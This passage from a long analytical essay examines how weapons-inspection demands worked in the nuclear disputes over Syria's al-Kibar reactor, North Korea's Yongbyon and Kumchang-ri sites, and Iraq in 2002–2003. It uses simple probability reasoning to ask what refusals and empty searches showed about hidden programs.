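| Could a demand have changed the decision? | Only by changing the fuel or who controlled it | Probably | Only if Syria dismantled the reactor |

The first row matters because a demand is less useful when the government is already nearly sure. The earlier delay calculation started from 40 percent suspicion. At that level, if a search never missed, the moderate demand was worthwhile as long as a guilty state had less than a 30 percent chance of escaping with its program. At 95 percent suspicion, the limit falls to about 1 percent, because so few strikes would hit an innocent state. A demand would therefore have been most useful for finding out the facts at al-Shifa, where the evidence was weakest and the building could not move. The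 calculation fits Osirak badly because everyone knew about the reactor and the dispute was over its future use.

At al-Kibar, a demand could have been useful mainly as coercive diplomacy. Bush's plan depended on Assad preferring to lose the reactor peacefully. Assad's obstruction of the IAEA after 2007 suggests that he would have stalled, but by then the reactor was already gone and he had only embarrassment to avoid. In 2013, with an American strike apparently imminent, he gave up most of his chemical weapons. Olmert could reasonably have answered that such a process takes months and that the reactor might start up within weeks. Staged deadlines would have partly answered that objection, but Israel would still have lost the advantage of surprise.

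The raid destroyed the reactor but not the uranium, which inspectors did not see for almost nineteen years. Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site after US-Israel deal* (2026) reports that Israel threatened to bomb a store of Assad-era nuclear material, apparently the one that Syria disclosed in July, before Washington arranged for the IAEA to deal with it. American officials had described the material as yellowcake, a form of refined ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors instead found finished fuel rods, which they measured and put under seal. The new Syrian government had strong reasons to disown Assad's program, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what Assad would have done in 2007.

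## North Korea, 1993–1999: one inspection refused, one allowed

In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection demand, and in the crisis that followed, the United States prepared to attack the North Korean nuclear complex in 1994. The reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed thirteen years later, resembled the one at that complex. In 1999 North Korea let Americans into a huge tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, and they found it empty.

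### What the samples showed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. It said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods in its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors then took samples of the plutonium and its waste, and swabbed the equipment. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes three ways in which the results contradicted the declaration.

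The swabs gave the wrong dates. They came from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock:

americium-241 / remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

Here t is the number of years since purification. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The swabs indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

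The plutonium also didn't match the waste. If both came from the same fuel rods, they should have contained plutonium isotopes in the same proportions, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves that don't make a pair. There should therefore have been undeclared plutonium that matched the waste, and more waste that matched the declared plutonium. The isotopes also implied that the fuel had been in the reactor for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, and so contained more plutonium.

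None of this showed how much plutonium was missing. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have secretly unloaded its main reactor, which American intelligence had seen shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that the fuel it could have removed during that shutdown contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

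North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

### Two waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist. Separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide, so the agency wanted to find the waste.

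In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building near the separation plant, where they saw one story and some military equipment. Satellite photographs the agency received later showed that the building had once had two stories. Someone had piled earth around the lower one, and earlier pictures showed trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. At a second site, the photographs showed what looked like a Soviet-type outdoor waste store, similar to one the agency knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Workers had since covered it with soil, removed the road and planted trees.

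The agency first asked informally to go back and take samples, hoping to make it easier for North Korea to agree. After two months without success, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. The agency had never before demanded one at an undeclared site. Its board endorsed the request on 25 February and told Blix to report within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT.

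The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints North Korea's reasons. Its government said that the sites were military and that the United States had fabricated the evidence. It also said that if it opened one base, the United States would demand another, and it objected to Team Spirit, an American–South Korean military exercise then under way.

The agency asked only to see the space under one building and to take samples there and at the buried site. Both were within a nuclear research center, and the agency offered to discuss managed access. Because the demand was narrow, the refusal was fairly good evidence that North Korea was hiding something, but it was poor evidence of how much. An inspection would have exposed a false declaration whether the government had hidden 50 grams of plutonium or 10 kilograms. If it was equally likely to refuse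 in either case, the refusal could not help Washington judge whether it had hidden enough for a bomb.

### June 1994

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, days before it would have taken effect. A year of talks followed without agreement on the two sites. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the reactor's nearly 8,000 fuel rods without the checks the agency had asked for.

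Inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, which could show whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced a first load removed in 1989. Position mattered because fuel in the center receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be an original from the edge or a replacement from the middle. North Korea offered samples only after the rods had gone into a storage pond, when nobody could tell where each had been. It unloaded the fuel around the clock, using a machine previously unknown to Western intelligence, and on 2 June the agency announced that it could no longer select rods from known positions.

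The delay since the original demand had let North Korea destroy some of the best evidence about its past nuclear activity. The unloaded fuel also posed a new danger because it contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs once separated. The United States broke off talks and sought United Nations sanctions, which China and Japan resisted.

American officials were also preparing for war. According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, William Perry, then defense secretary, and his assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, later wrote that they had readied plans to strike Yongbyon and mobilize hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow. They recalled that North Korea had ejected the inspectors, but Albright, writing in 1994, reported that inspectors were still watching the spent fuel in June. If he was right, Washington could expect some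 warning before North Korea began extracting the plutonium, and had less reason to strike at once.

South Korea would have suffered most from a war. Its defense minister told Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to a cable released by the National Security Archive (2014).

In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to see the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. He traveled as a private citizen, although the White House had briefed him on its position, according to *Call to Carter on North Korea*, a memo by the national security adviser (Lake, 1994). On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its nuclear program and he would suspend the push for sanctions. North Korea promised not to refuel the reactor or separate the plutonium while talks continued, and to let inspectors stay to verify this. It did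 not agree to an investigation of its past nuclear activities.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 extended this bargain. North Korea would freeze and eventually give up its plutonium plants in exchange for two reactors less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until the reactors were ready. Sanctions, military preparations and the offer of talks had all come in June, so it is hard to say which persuaded Kim.

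Clinton and his advisers had decided to leave the original question open. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, quotes a history by three former officials, who say the administration thought it more urgent to stop the production of new plutonium than to account for the old. The quantities support that choice. Albright had projected that the small reactor and a larger one under construction could together make about 535 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2008. Lewis estimated that North Korea had separated 30 to 60 kilograms by about then. Albright's projection assumed that the larger reactor would start in 1997 and run reliably, but even a small fraction of the difference exceeds the 7 to 14 kilograms in dispute.

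Albright (2000) recalled in *Presentations by David Albright* that in 1994 everyone thought inspections would resume in about five years. They had not resumed when the framework collapsed. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of cheating and stopped oil shipments. *Did North Korea Cheat* recounts that Pyongyang then expelled the inspectors and resumed separating plutonium.

In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records. Albright found them consistent with its claim that it had separated no significant amount of plutonium before 1992, and thought they would have been very hard to forge. Lewis still considered the early suspicions reasonable, but noted that the State Department's intelligence bureau had doubted from the start that North Korea had enough for a bomb. North Korea may therefore have been hiding much less when it refused the inspection in 1993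 than most American analysts believed.

### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building another nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. FAS's *Kumchangni* puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a reactor eight times as powerful as the one at Yongbyon. South Korean reports described an artificial lake, high-voltage wire and a large guard force. All this could also fit an ordinary military site. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department official, drew on his visits to the country to argue that it put many kinds of facilities underground. He urged an inspection before anyone reached a conclusion.

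Members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil, which would have endangered the freeze. North Korea asked for $300 million to open the site but later dropped the demand. It also reportedly sought a million tons of food, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. On 16 March 1999, North Korea agreed to repeated visits, and the United States promised a project to improve North Korean potato harvests. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright denied agreeing to any compensation, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999). The United States announced 100,000 tons of food aid six days after the agreement.

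A team of 14 Americans visited the site from 20 to 22 May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) contains the State Department's account. The team measured every underground area in the main complex, filmed the tunnels and photographed agreed buildings on the surface. It chose its own route and pace, and crossed the tunnels several times. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

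The State Department concluded that the site held no plutonium reactor or separation plant, finished or unfinished. The tunnels were the wrong shape and size for a reactor and poorly designed for a separation plant, though they might be able to house either after substantial changes. A second team found nothing different in May 2000.

Reporters asked whether North Korea, which had had months of notice, could have emptied the tunnels before the inspectors arrived. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, replied that digging had not reached the stage at which builders would bring in nuclear equipment, and that the United States had other ways of watching the site (U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999)). This is a good answer for a reactor, whose foundations and shielding would have been hard to remove without a trace, but a weaker one for a few crates or a small laboratory.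 The published list of the team's activities includes no sampling, and Rubin would not say whether the team had brought back any material.

The team also did not establish what the tunnels were for. North Korea had called the site a food store and, at another time, a national security facility. The Americans could set both explanations aside because they were asking only whether the site was nuclear. They secured the right to return so they could check its future use.

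### Why the second demand succeeded

The Americans needed to know only what was at Kumchang-ri in May 1999, which they could find out with cameras and measuring equipment. At Yongbyon, the agency was trying to reconstruct several years of secret work. Waste in the tanks might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made, but if the tanks were empty, the agency still would not have known whether North Korea had moved the waste or never produced any.

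The two inspections also carried different risks for North Korea. Incriminating findings at Yongbyon would have proved that it had lied to the agency and could have led the Security Council to punish it. At Kumchang-ri there was no false declaration to expose, and the suspicions about the site were wrong. North Korea revealed little beyond the layout of some unfinished tunnels and stood to gain food and better relations. The visit is therefore weak evidence that North Korea would have accepted the same offer for a site that contained a reactor.

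It also helped that the United States made the second demand itself, because in 1999 it could provide the political reward as well. The IAEA had a legal right to ask for the first inspection but little to offer in return. In a September 1993 letter circulated by the United Nations, North Korea's atomic energy minister complained that the agency insisted only on inspection, even though the dispute was political.

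### Paying for access

Offering a payment can make a refusal stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose a payment raised acceptance of the moderate demand in the first worked example from 60 to 90 percent among innocent states, but only from 10 to 15 percent among guilty ones, because it costs less to overcome an innocent state's pride than to persuade a guilty state to give up its weapons program. A refusal would then raise suspicion to 85 percent instead of 60.

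Paying for inspections also gives a government that has received food for showing an empty tunnel a reason to dig another one, or at least to refuse the next request until someone makes an offer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about the $300 million it had first demanded. This may not all have been payment for access, since the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the United States had given 500,000 tons the year before. But CBS News reported that Washington had pledged that earlier food during the access talks, so it may also have been part of the bargain.

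The visit also left the rest of the country unexamined. The *Perry Report*, the policy review that Perry led for Clinton, warned that access to Kumchang-ri had addressed only some of the concerns about continuing weapons work. North Korea acknowledged a uranium enrichment program in 2009 and in 2010 showed American visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* reports that US officials thought there were probably other, hidden plants. It is unclear how far the enrichment work had progressed by 1999. A centrifuge plant is much smaller than a reactor and needs far less cooling, so signs like the large excavation and artificial lake that drew attention to Kumchang-ri would have been little help in finding one.

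## Iraq, 2002–2003: inspections that did not prevent the war

Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors in Iraq went to more than 500 sites and got into every one they asked to see. They did not find that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons or had revived its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. The team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991.

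### What the first inspectors left unsettled

The ceasefire resolution that ended the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), the rest. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, counts almost 300 inspections by the end of 1998. The inspectors destroyed 38,500 munitions and 480,000 liters of chemical agents. Iraqi officials bugged the inspectors' hotels, fired over their heads and removed evidence from sites. American intelligence learned of Iraq's biological weapons program only in 1995, with help from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected that year.

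When the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, they still could not account for about 31,600 chemical munitions and 4,000 tons of the chemicals used to make such weapons. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved at that point, although the agency still had questions about the old program. When inspections resumed in 2002, the IAEA mainly had to find out what Iraq had done in the previous four years, while the other inspectors also had to establish what had happened to weapons made before 1991.

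### Resolution 1441

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, after President George W. Bush had implied that the United States would act if the United Nations did not. The resolution found Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq had seven days to accept and 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programs. Inspections had to start within 45 days, but the resolution did not specify how long they should last or what result would end them.

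The inspectors gained stronger powers. They could enter any site at once, including the presidential palaces, which had been subject to special conditions since 1998. They could freeze movement around a site, demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programs, and interview people without Iraqi officials present, inside or outside the country. The IAEA again handled nuclear matters, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, handled the rest. UNMOVIC's head was Hans Blix, who had demanded the special inspection in North Korea when he ran the IAEA.

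A "further material breach" would consist of false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully. Squassoni explains that some governments thought an omission was enough, while others thought Iraq also had to obstruct the inspectors. The first reading made war more likely because it set a lower threshold.

Iraq delivered a 12,000-page declaration on 7 December, mostly recycled from old declarations, and maintained that it had no prohibited weapons. On 19 December, when inspectors had been at work for just over three weeks, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the gaps in it "another material breach". The State Department published seven examples of omissions, including Iraq's alleged efforts to buy uranium from Niger. If Iraq had made no such efforts, the United States would have judged even a truthful declaration incomplete on that point.

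### The inspections

UNMOVIC and the IAEA inspected sites in Iraq from 27 November to 17 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148, a combined average of almost nine a day. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that more than 250 staff from 60 countries were in Iraq by mid-February, including about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors and 15 from the IAEA. The inspectors gave no notice of their visits and saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance which sites they would visit.

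Interviews went less well. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted its terms. Others wanted an Iraqi official in the room or a tape of the conversation. A scientist with something to hide might ask for this, but so might an innocent one who needed to show his government what he had said. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, and two of them agreed to speak alone and unrecorded. The war began before either body had interviewed anyone abroad.

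Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, had argued before the inspections that this kind of disarmament was bound to fail. He thought that giving Iraqi scientists 100 American residence permits would have quickly accounted for the weapons. After the invasion he ran the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons and published its findings in the Duelfer report of 2004.

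### The nuclear evidence

Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminum tubes, 81 millimeters in diameter. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Powell told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than comparable American rockets required.

The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge specialists and examined design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and sample tubes. It found that the tubes' precise specifications came from Iraq's attempts to copy a rocket. Before 1987 Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets and copied the dimensions, and when the copies worked badly, successive committees changed the specifications. Mohamed ElBaradei reported on 7 March, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that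 the tubes were probably unrelated to centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them for enrichment. His inspectors also examined magnets that Iraq had bought since 1998 and found that none of the declared designs could be used directly in a centrifuge. The Duelfer report later also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

The uranium allegation depended on documents describing a sale by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The IAEA questioned both governments and compared the documents with genuine correspondence from Niger. It concluded that the documents were forged, and outside experts agreed. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Democracy Now!, the forgers used names and titles that did not match the people in office at the time.

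The IAEA added that a forged contract did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. An Iraqi official had visited Niger in 1999, and a 2004 British review of intelligence still considered the British government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, because the claim drew on other sources. The Duelfer report found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, though it found that Iraq had turned down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman.

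Satellite photographs had also shown new or rebuilt structures at former nuclear sites. Inspectors visited all of them by late January and found no prohibited nuclear work. On 7 March ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He did not claim that the work was finished, and the agency wrote in its final report that it had too little time for a complete assessment. But inspectors had checked the most specific allegations and found innocent explanations or forgeries. These findings were more valuable than a search that found nothing, because each removed a reason for the original suspicion.

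### The chemical and biological evidence

Powell also told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. This was hard for inspectors to check because a truck can leave before they arrive. UNMOVIC searched for the laboratories at several declared and undeclared sites. *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), delivered on 7 March, described mobile food-testing laboratories, workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing illegal. Blix wanted random checks on road traffic, which would have needed more staff.

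The Duelfer report found no evidence that the mobile laboratories had ever existed. American forces captured two suspicious trailers in 2003, and for a time officials presented them as proof. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen for weather balloons. The allegation came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

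Iraq had produced anthrax and the nerve agent VX before 1991 and said it had destroyed the remaining stocks in the summer of 1991, without outsiders present. UNMOVIC suspected that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and that about 10,000 liters might still exist. An Iraqi document also suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that these stocks existed, though he could not rule it out.

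To find what is left, an inspector must subtract what a state used and destroyed from what it produced, and both figures may be uncertain. If a hypothetical state made between 9,000 and 12,000 liters of an agent and destroyed between 6,000 and 9,000, the remainder could be anything from nothing to 6,000 liters. Measuring the destroyed material exactly would still leave a range of 3,000 liters, because the amount produced would remain uncertain.

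Iraq proposed measuring the residue of anthrax and VX ingredients that it had poured into the ground years earlier, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this would give reliable quantities. Iraq was more helpful when it named 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons material, and when it dug up a disposal site and found eight complete bombs, two of them still full of liquid. Inspectors collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results available by mid-February were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Even so, according to UNMOVIC's report of May 2003, neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the list of open questions.

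The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agents by 1992. It found only a few old chemical munitions, but in 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs over several years. All were made before 1991, and many were corroded. They were leftovers rather than the active arsenal Powell had described, but they show how much hundreds of inspections can miss in a large country.

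### Missiles and intelligence tips

Iraq itself declared the evidence of its clearest violation. It reported its Al Samoud 2 missile and test flights beyond the 150-kilometer limit, but argued that the missile was legal. UNMOVIC invited missile experts from several governments to study the data, and in February they concluded unanimously that both versions of the missile could exceed the limit. Iraq accepted an order to destroy them, and the work began on 1 March. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council. By 14 March, teams had destroyed 65 missiles and 42 warheads, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003).

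The dispute shows inspection working as its supporters hoped, because the two sides disagreed about a measurable fact that they could take to technical experts. It also gave critics a reason for doubt, because Iraq had tested forbidden missiles while under sanctions. The Duelfer report later found designs for missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers, though Iraq had produced none.

Foreign intelligence agencies also gave inspectors the names of suspicious sites. On 16 January, one tip led them to a scientist's home, where they found more than 2,000 pages, mostly about using lasers to enrich uranium. The documents described work from before 1991. Other tips led to sites with no prohibited items, though some held conventional ammunition. Blix noted that Iraq was moving such ammunition around the country, so a truck leaving a depot was poor evidence of chemical weapons. For this reason, he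 questioned Powell's example of satellite pictures, taken weeks apart, that supposedly showed Iraq clearing a depot before an inspection.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a Senate committee on 11 February that the United States had given the inspectors every site of high or moderate value. The agency acknowledged a year later that it had held back 21 of 105 such sites. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to go than twice as many inspectors. But if the best intelligence led inspectors to empty buildings, that cast doubt on the intelligence itself, and Powell's speech had relied on some of the same agencies.

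### Why Iraq looked guilty

In the spring of 1991, Iraqi weapons scientists advised the government to declare everything at once, since it could hardly hide programs with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel overruled them and ordered officials to reveal only what foreigners already knew. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023) describes officials trucking documents out of the back of a site as inspectors came in at the front. It is a talk given at Oxford that draws on Iraqi and United Nations papers. Inspectors photographed a convoy loaded with nuclear equipment, and after days of denial Iraq admitted to a nuclear weapons program.

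That summer Iraq secretly destroyed weapons, which removed most of the danger but also the best evidence that it was gone. After his capture in 2003, Saddam conceded to American interrogators that destroying the weapons without United Nations supervision had been a mistake.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq then faced a choice between keeping sanctions in place by continuing its denials and making new admissions that would confirm it had lied, with no assurance that the Security Council would lift sanctions in return. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another" (Gudrun Harrer's history of the inspections, quoted in Milan (2020), *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*). By October 1991 the CIA had concluded that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mostly to keep its options open. Braut-Hegghammer considers this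 a sensible judgment at the time but says nobody seriously revisited it when Iraq's behavior changed.

Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. In August 1995 he ordered full cooperation, and by 2002 ministers were spending hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some subordinates still hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, some hoping to sell them and others waiting for the regime to fall. According to the Iraq Survey Group, biological weapons staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to admit it, so they could not honestly tell inspectors where it had gone. Even senior officials doubted Saddam's word that Iraq had no weapons.

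This weakens a natural inference from Iraq's conduct. Nuclear papers found in a private house are much weaker evidence of the government's intentions if the owner hid them for his own reasons than if, as an inspector may suppose, the government put them there.

The Duelfer report puts more weight on Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in that war, and he told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American response to keeping inspectors out. His statement is weak evidence for the deliberate ambiguity that Koblentz looked for and did not find, because he was explaining his conduct to his captors. Fear of Iran could help explain why he kept inspectors out until 2002, but it does not fit well with the following months, when Iraq publicly declared that it had no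 such weapons and opened its palaces to prove it.

Iraq had a better-documented reason to distrust inspectors. In the 1990s it complained that some of them were gathering intelligence to help choose targets for air strikes. Squassoni reports that some of these claims proved true.

None of this relieved Iraq of the duty to account for its weapons. Resolution 1441 required it either to hand them over or to present convincing evidence that they no longer existed, and Blix insisted that finding this evidence was not his inspectors' task. American officials held up South Africa as a model because it had built a few nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then worked openly with the IAEA for two years. But South Africa had much better records and a government that wanted to disclose them. Iraq had destroyed many of its records along with its weapons, and it still had to prove that no weapons were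 left.

### Why an empty search did not change minds

The Bush administration argued that the inspectors' failure to find weapons showed how well Iraq hid them. Tenet told the Senate that without full data and access from Saddam, inspectors had little chance of finding anything. This argument is logically consistent, but it removes most of the value of a search.

Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and a search found nothing. If he thought the search had a 70 percent chance of finding a real program, his suspicion should fall to 73 percent. If he thought the chance was only 10 percent, it should fall only to 89 percent. Suppose he also considered a missed program nine times as bad as a mistaken war, as an official might after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By the rule set out earlier, he would favor war until his suspicion fell below 10 percent. That would take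 four independent searches that found nothing if each had a 70 percent chance of finding a real program, or 42 if each had a 10 percent chance.

Searches of different sites in one country are seldom independent, so an official could rationally dismiss hundreds of empty sites. He had less excuse for ignoring the IAEA's findings about the aluminum tubes and the Niger documents. If his 90 percent confidence rested partly on that evidence, he should have lowered it to what it would have been without the evidence, regardless of whether he thought inspectors could find hidden weapons.

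Debs and Monteiro apply to Iraq their model of a government that attacks because it cannot see what its rival is doing. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. If he is right, officials did not regard the inspections as a test. Historians still disagree about what officials wanted. According to Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), some scholars think the main aim was to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, while others think it was to extend American dominance. Inspections could have removed the first motive but not the second. In March 2002, before the inspectors returned, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that a change of regime would be best for Iraq and the region, but that tough inspections would help.

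### The case for war and the case for more time

In March 2003, the strongest argument of the governments that favored war was that Iraq's cooperation depended on the threat of force. Blix said that inspections were going better than in the 1990s perhaps because of "strong outside pressure". According to the United Nations, some members argued at the Council meeting of 7 March that Iraq had not made a strategic decision to disarm and was giving ground only because it faced an imminent attack. If so, it might stop cooperating when an attack no longer seemed likely. By then the United States and Britain had more than 200,000 troops around Iraq. Keeping them in the desert through the summer would have been difficult, and bringing them home would have weakened the threat.

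In the earlier delay calculation, the danger of waiting was that the rival could hide its program. In Iraq that danger was small while inspectors made unannounced visits and spy planes flew overhead. Waiting was difficult mainly because of the demands it placed on the attackers' armies. A government that masses troops to get inspectors in should therefore work out how long it can keep the troops in place and whether the inspectors can finish in that time.

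The inspectors expected to need more time than the American timetable for military action allowed. On 27 January ElBaradei said that a few more months would be "a valuable investment in peace". On 24 February France and Russia proposed a list of specific disarmament tasks, more inspectors and a progress report 120 days after the Council approved the program. On 7 March Blix said that resolving the main remaining issues would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated actively, and that long-term monitoring would continue afterwards. By the end of January, according to the later British inquiry into the war, Prime Minister Tony Blair had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March.

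More months of inspections would probably have strengthened the nuclear findings a great deal, since the IAEA was answering its questions quickly. They would have helped less with the anthrax, because Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence. The inspectors might have ended with a nearly clean nuclear report and a list of chemical and biological questions that nobody could answer. The Council would then have had to decide whether monitoring made that uncertainty acceptable.

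Supporters of the war could also argue that Iraq might rearm later. The Duelfer report concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan for doing so. Sanctions were already weakening before 2002. Open-ended monitoring, which the resolutions already required, could have eased this commitment problem, but the governments that went to war doubted that the Security Council would enforce it, as it had failed to do in 1998.

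### A deadline of 17 March

On 7 March the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a new resolution. Under the draft, reproduced in the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq "will have failed" to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded, on or before 17 March, that Iraq had shown full, unconditional, immediate and active cooperation.

The Security Council can act only if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes the decision. Normally, a government that wanted the Council to condemn Iraq needed those votes. Under the draft, however, Iraq would stand condemned on 17 March unless nine members voted to clear it, and either the United States or Britain could have vetoed that decision. The draft also set no measurable standard for full cooperation.

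On 12 March 2003, Britain proposed six tests of Iraq's compliance. Saddam would have to admit on television that he had concealed weapons and promise to give them up, and at least 30 scientists would have to go abroad with their families for interviews. Iraq would also have to surrender its anthrax or prove that it had destroyed it, finish destroying the Al Samoud 2 missiles, account for its unmanned aircraft, and hand over its mobile biological laboratories.

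Iraq could have met some of these demands quickly. It was already destroying the missiles, and it could have flown scientists abroad. But it could not hand over laboratories that did not exist. The demands for the laboratories and a televised confession assumed that Iraq had banned weapons programs, while inspectors were still trying to establish whether it did. A better test would have been one that Iraq could pass even if it had no such programs, such as letting inspectors stop and search trucks at random.

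The benchmarks might still have gained time if the sponsors had extended the deadline. Chile suggested about three more weeks, but Washington refused. France also rejected the British benchmarks. President Jacques Chirac had said on 10 March that France would vote against the resolution whatever the circumstances, and London and Washington blamed him for the failure. The French position gave undecided governments little reason to risk supporting a compromise. But even without a veto, the sponsors did not have the nine votes they needed, partly because of the short deadline.

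On 17 March they gave up on a vote. The same day, Blix sent the Council his list of remaining tasks, ten days early, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced that the inspectors would leave.

The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament, and that war was not a last resort in March 2003. It found that Saddam posed no imminent threat and that the government had presented its judgments about his weapons with unjustified certainty. It accepted that military action might have become necessary later, but thought containment could have continued for some time. These findings weaken the claim that inspections could achieve nothing more, especially since most members of the Security Council wanted them to continue. The inquiry was judging Britain's decision, however, so its findings do not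 settle why the United States went to war.

### The 48-hour ultimatum

On the evening of 17 March, Bush announced that the United States would attack unless Saddam and his two sons left Iraq within 48 hours. He did not ask Iraq to produce the anthrax, release a scientist for interview or open another site, so nothing the inspectors found in those two days could have met the demand. They flew out of Baghdad on the 18th with the help of the Iraqi authorities.

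The United States was now demanding a change of government, which George considered the hardest kind of demand to achieve by threats. It was also unclear what Saddam would gain by complying. Bush's spokesman said on 18 March that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left, though they hoped to do so peacefully. Saddam refused to leave, and the bombing began on 19 March, Washington time.

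## Libya, 2003: disarmament and the test of its completeness

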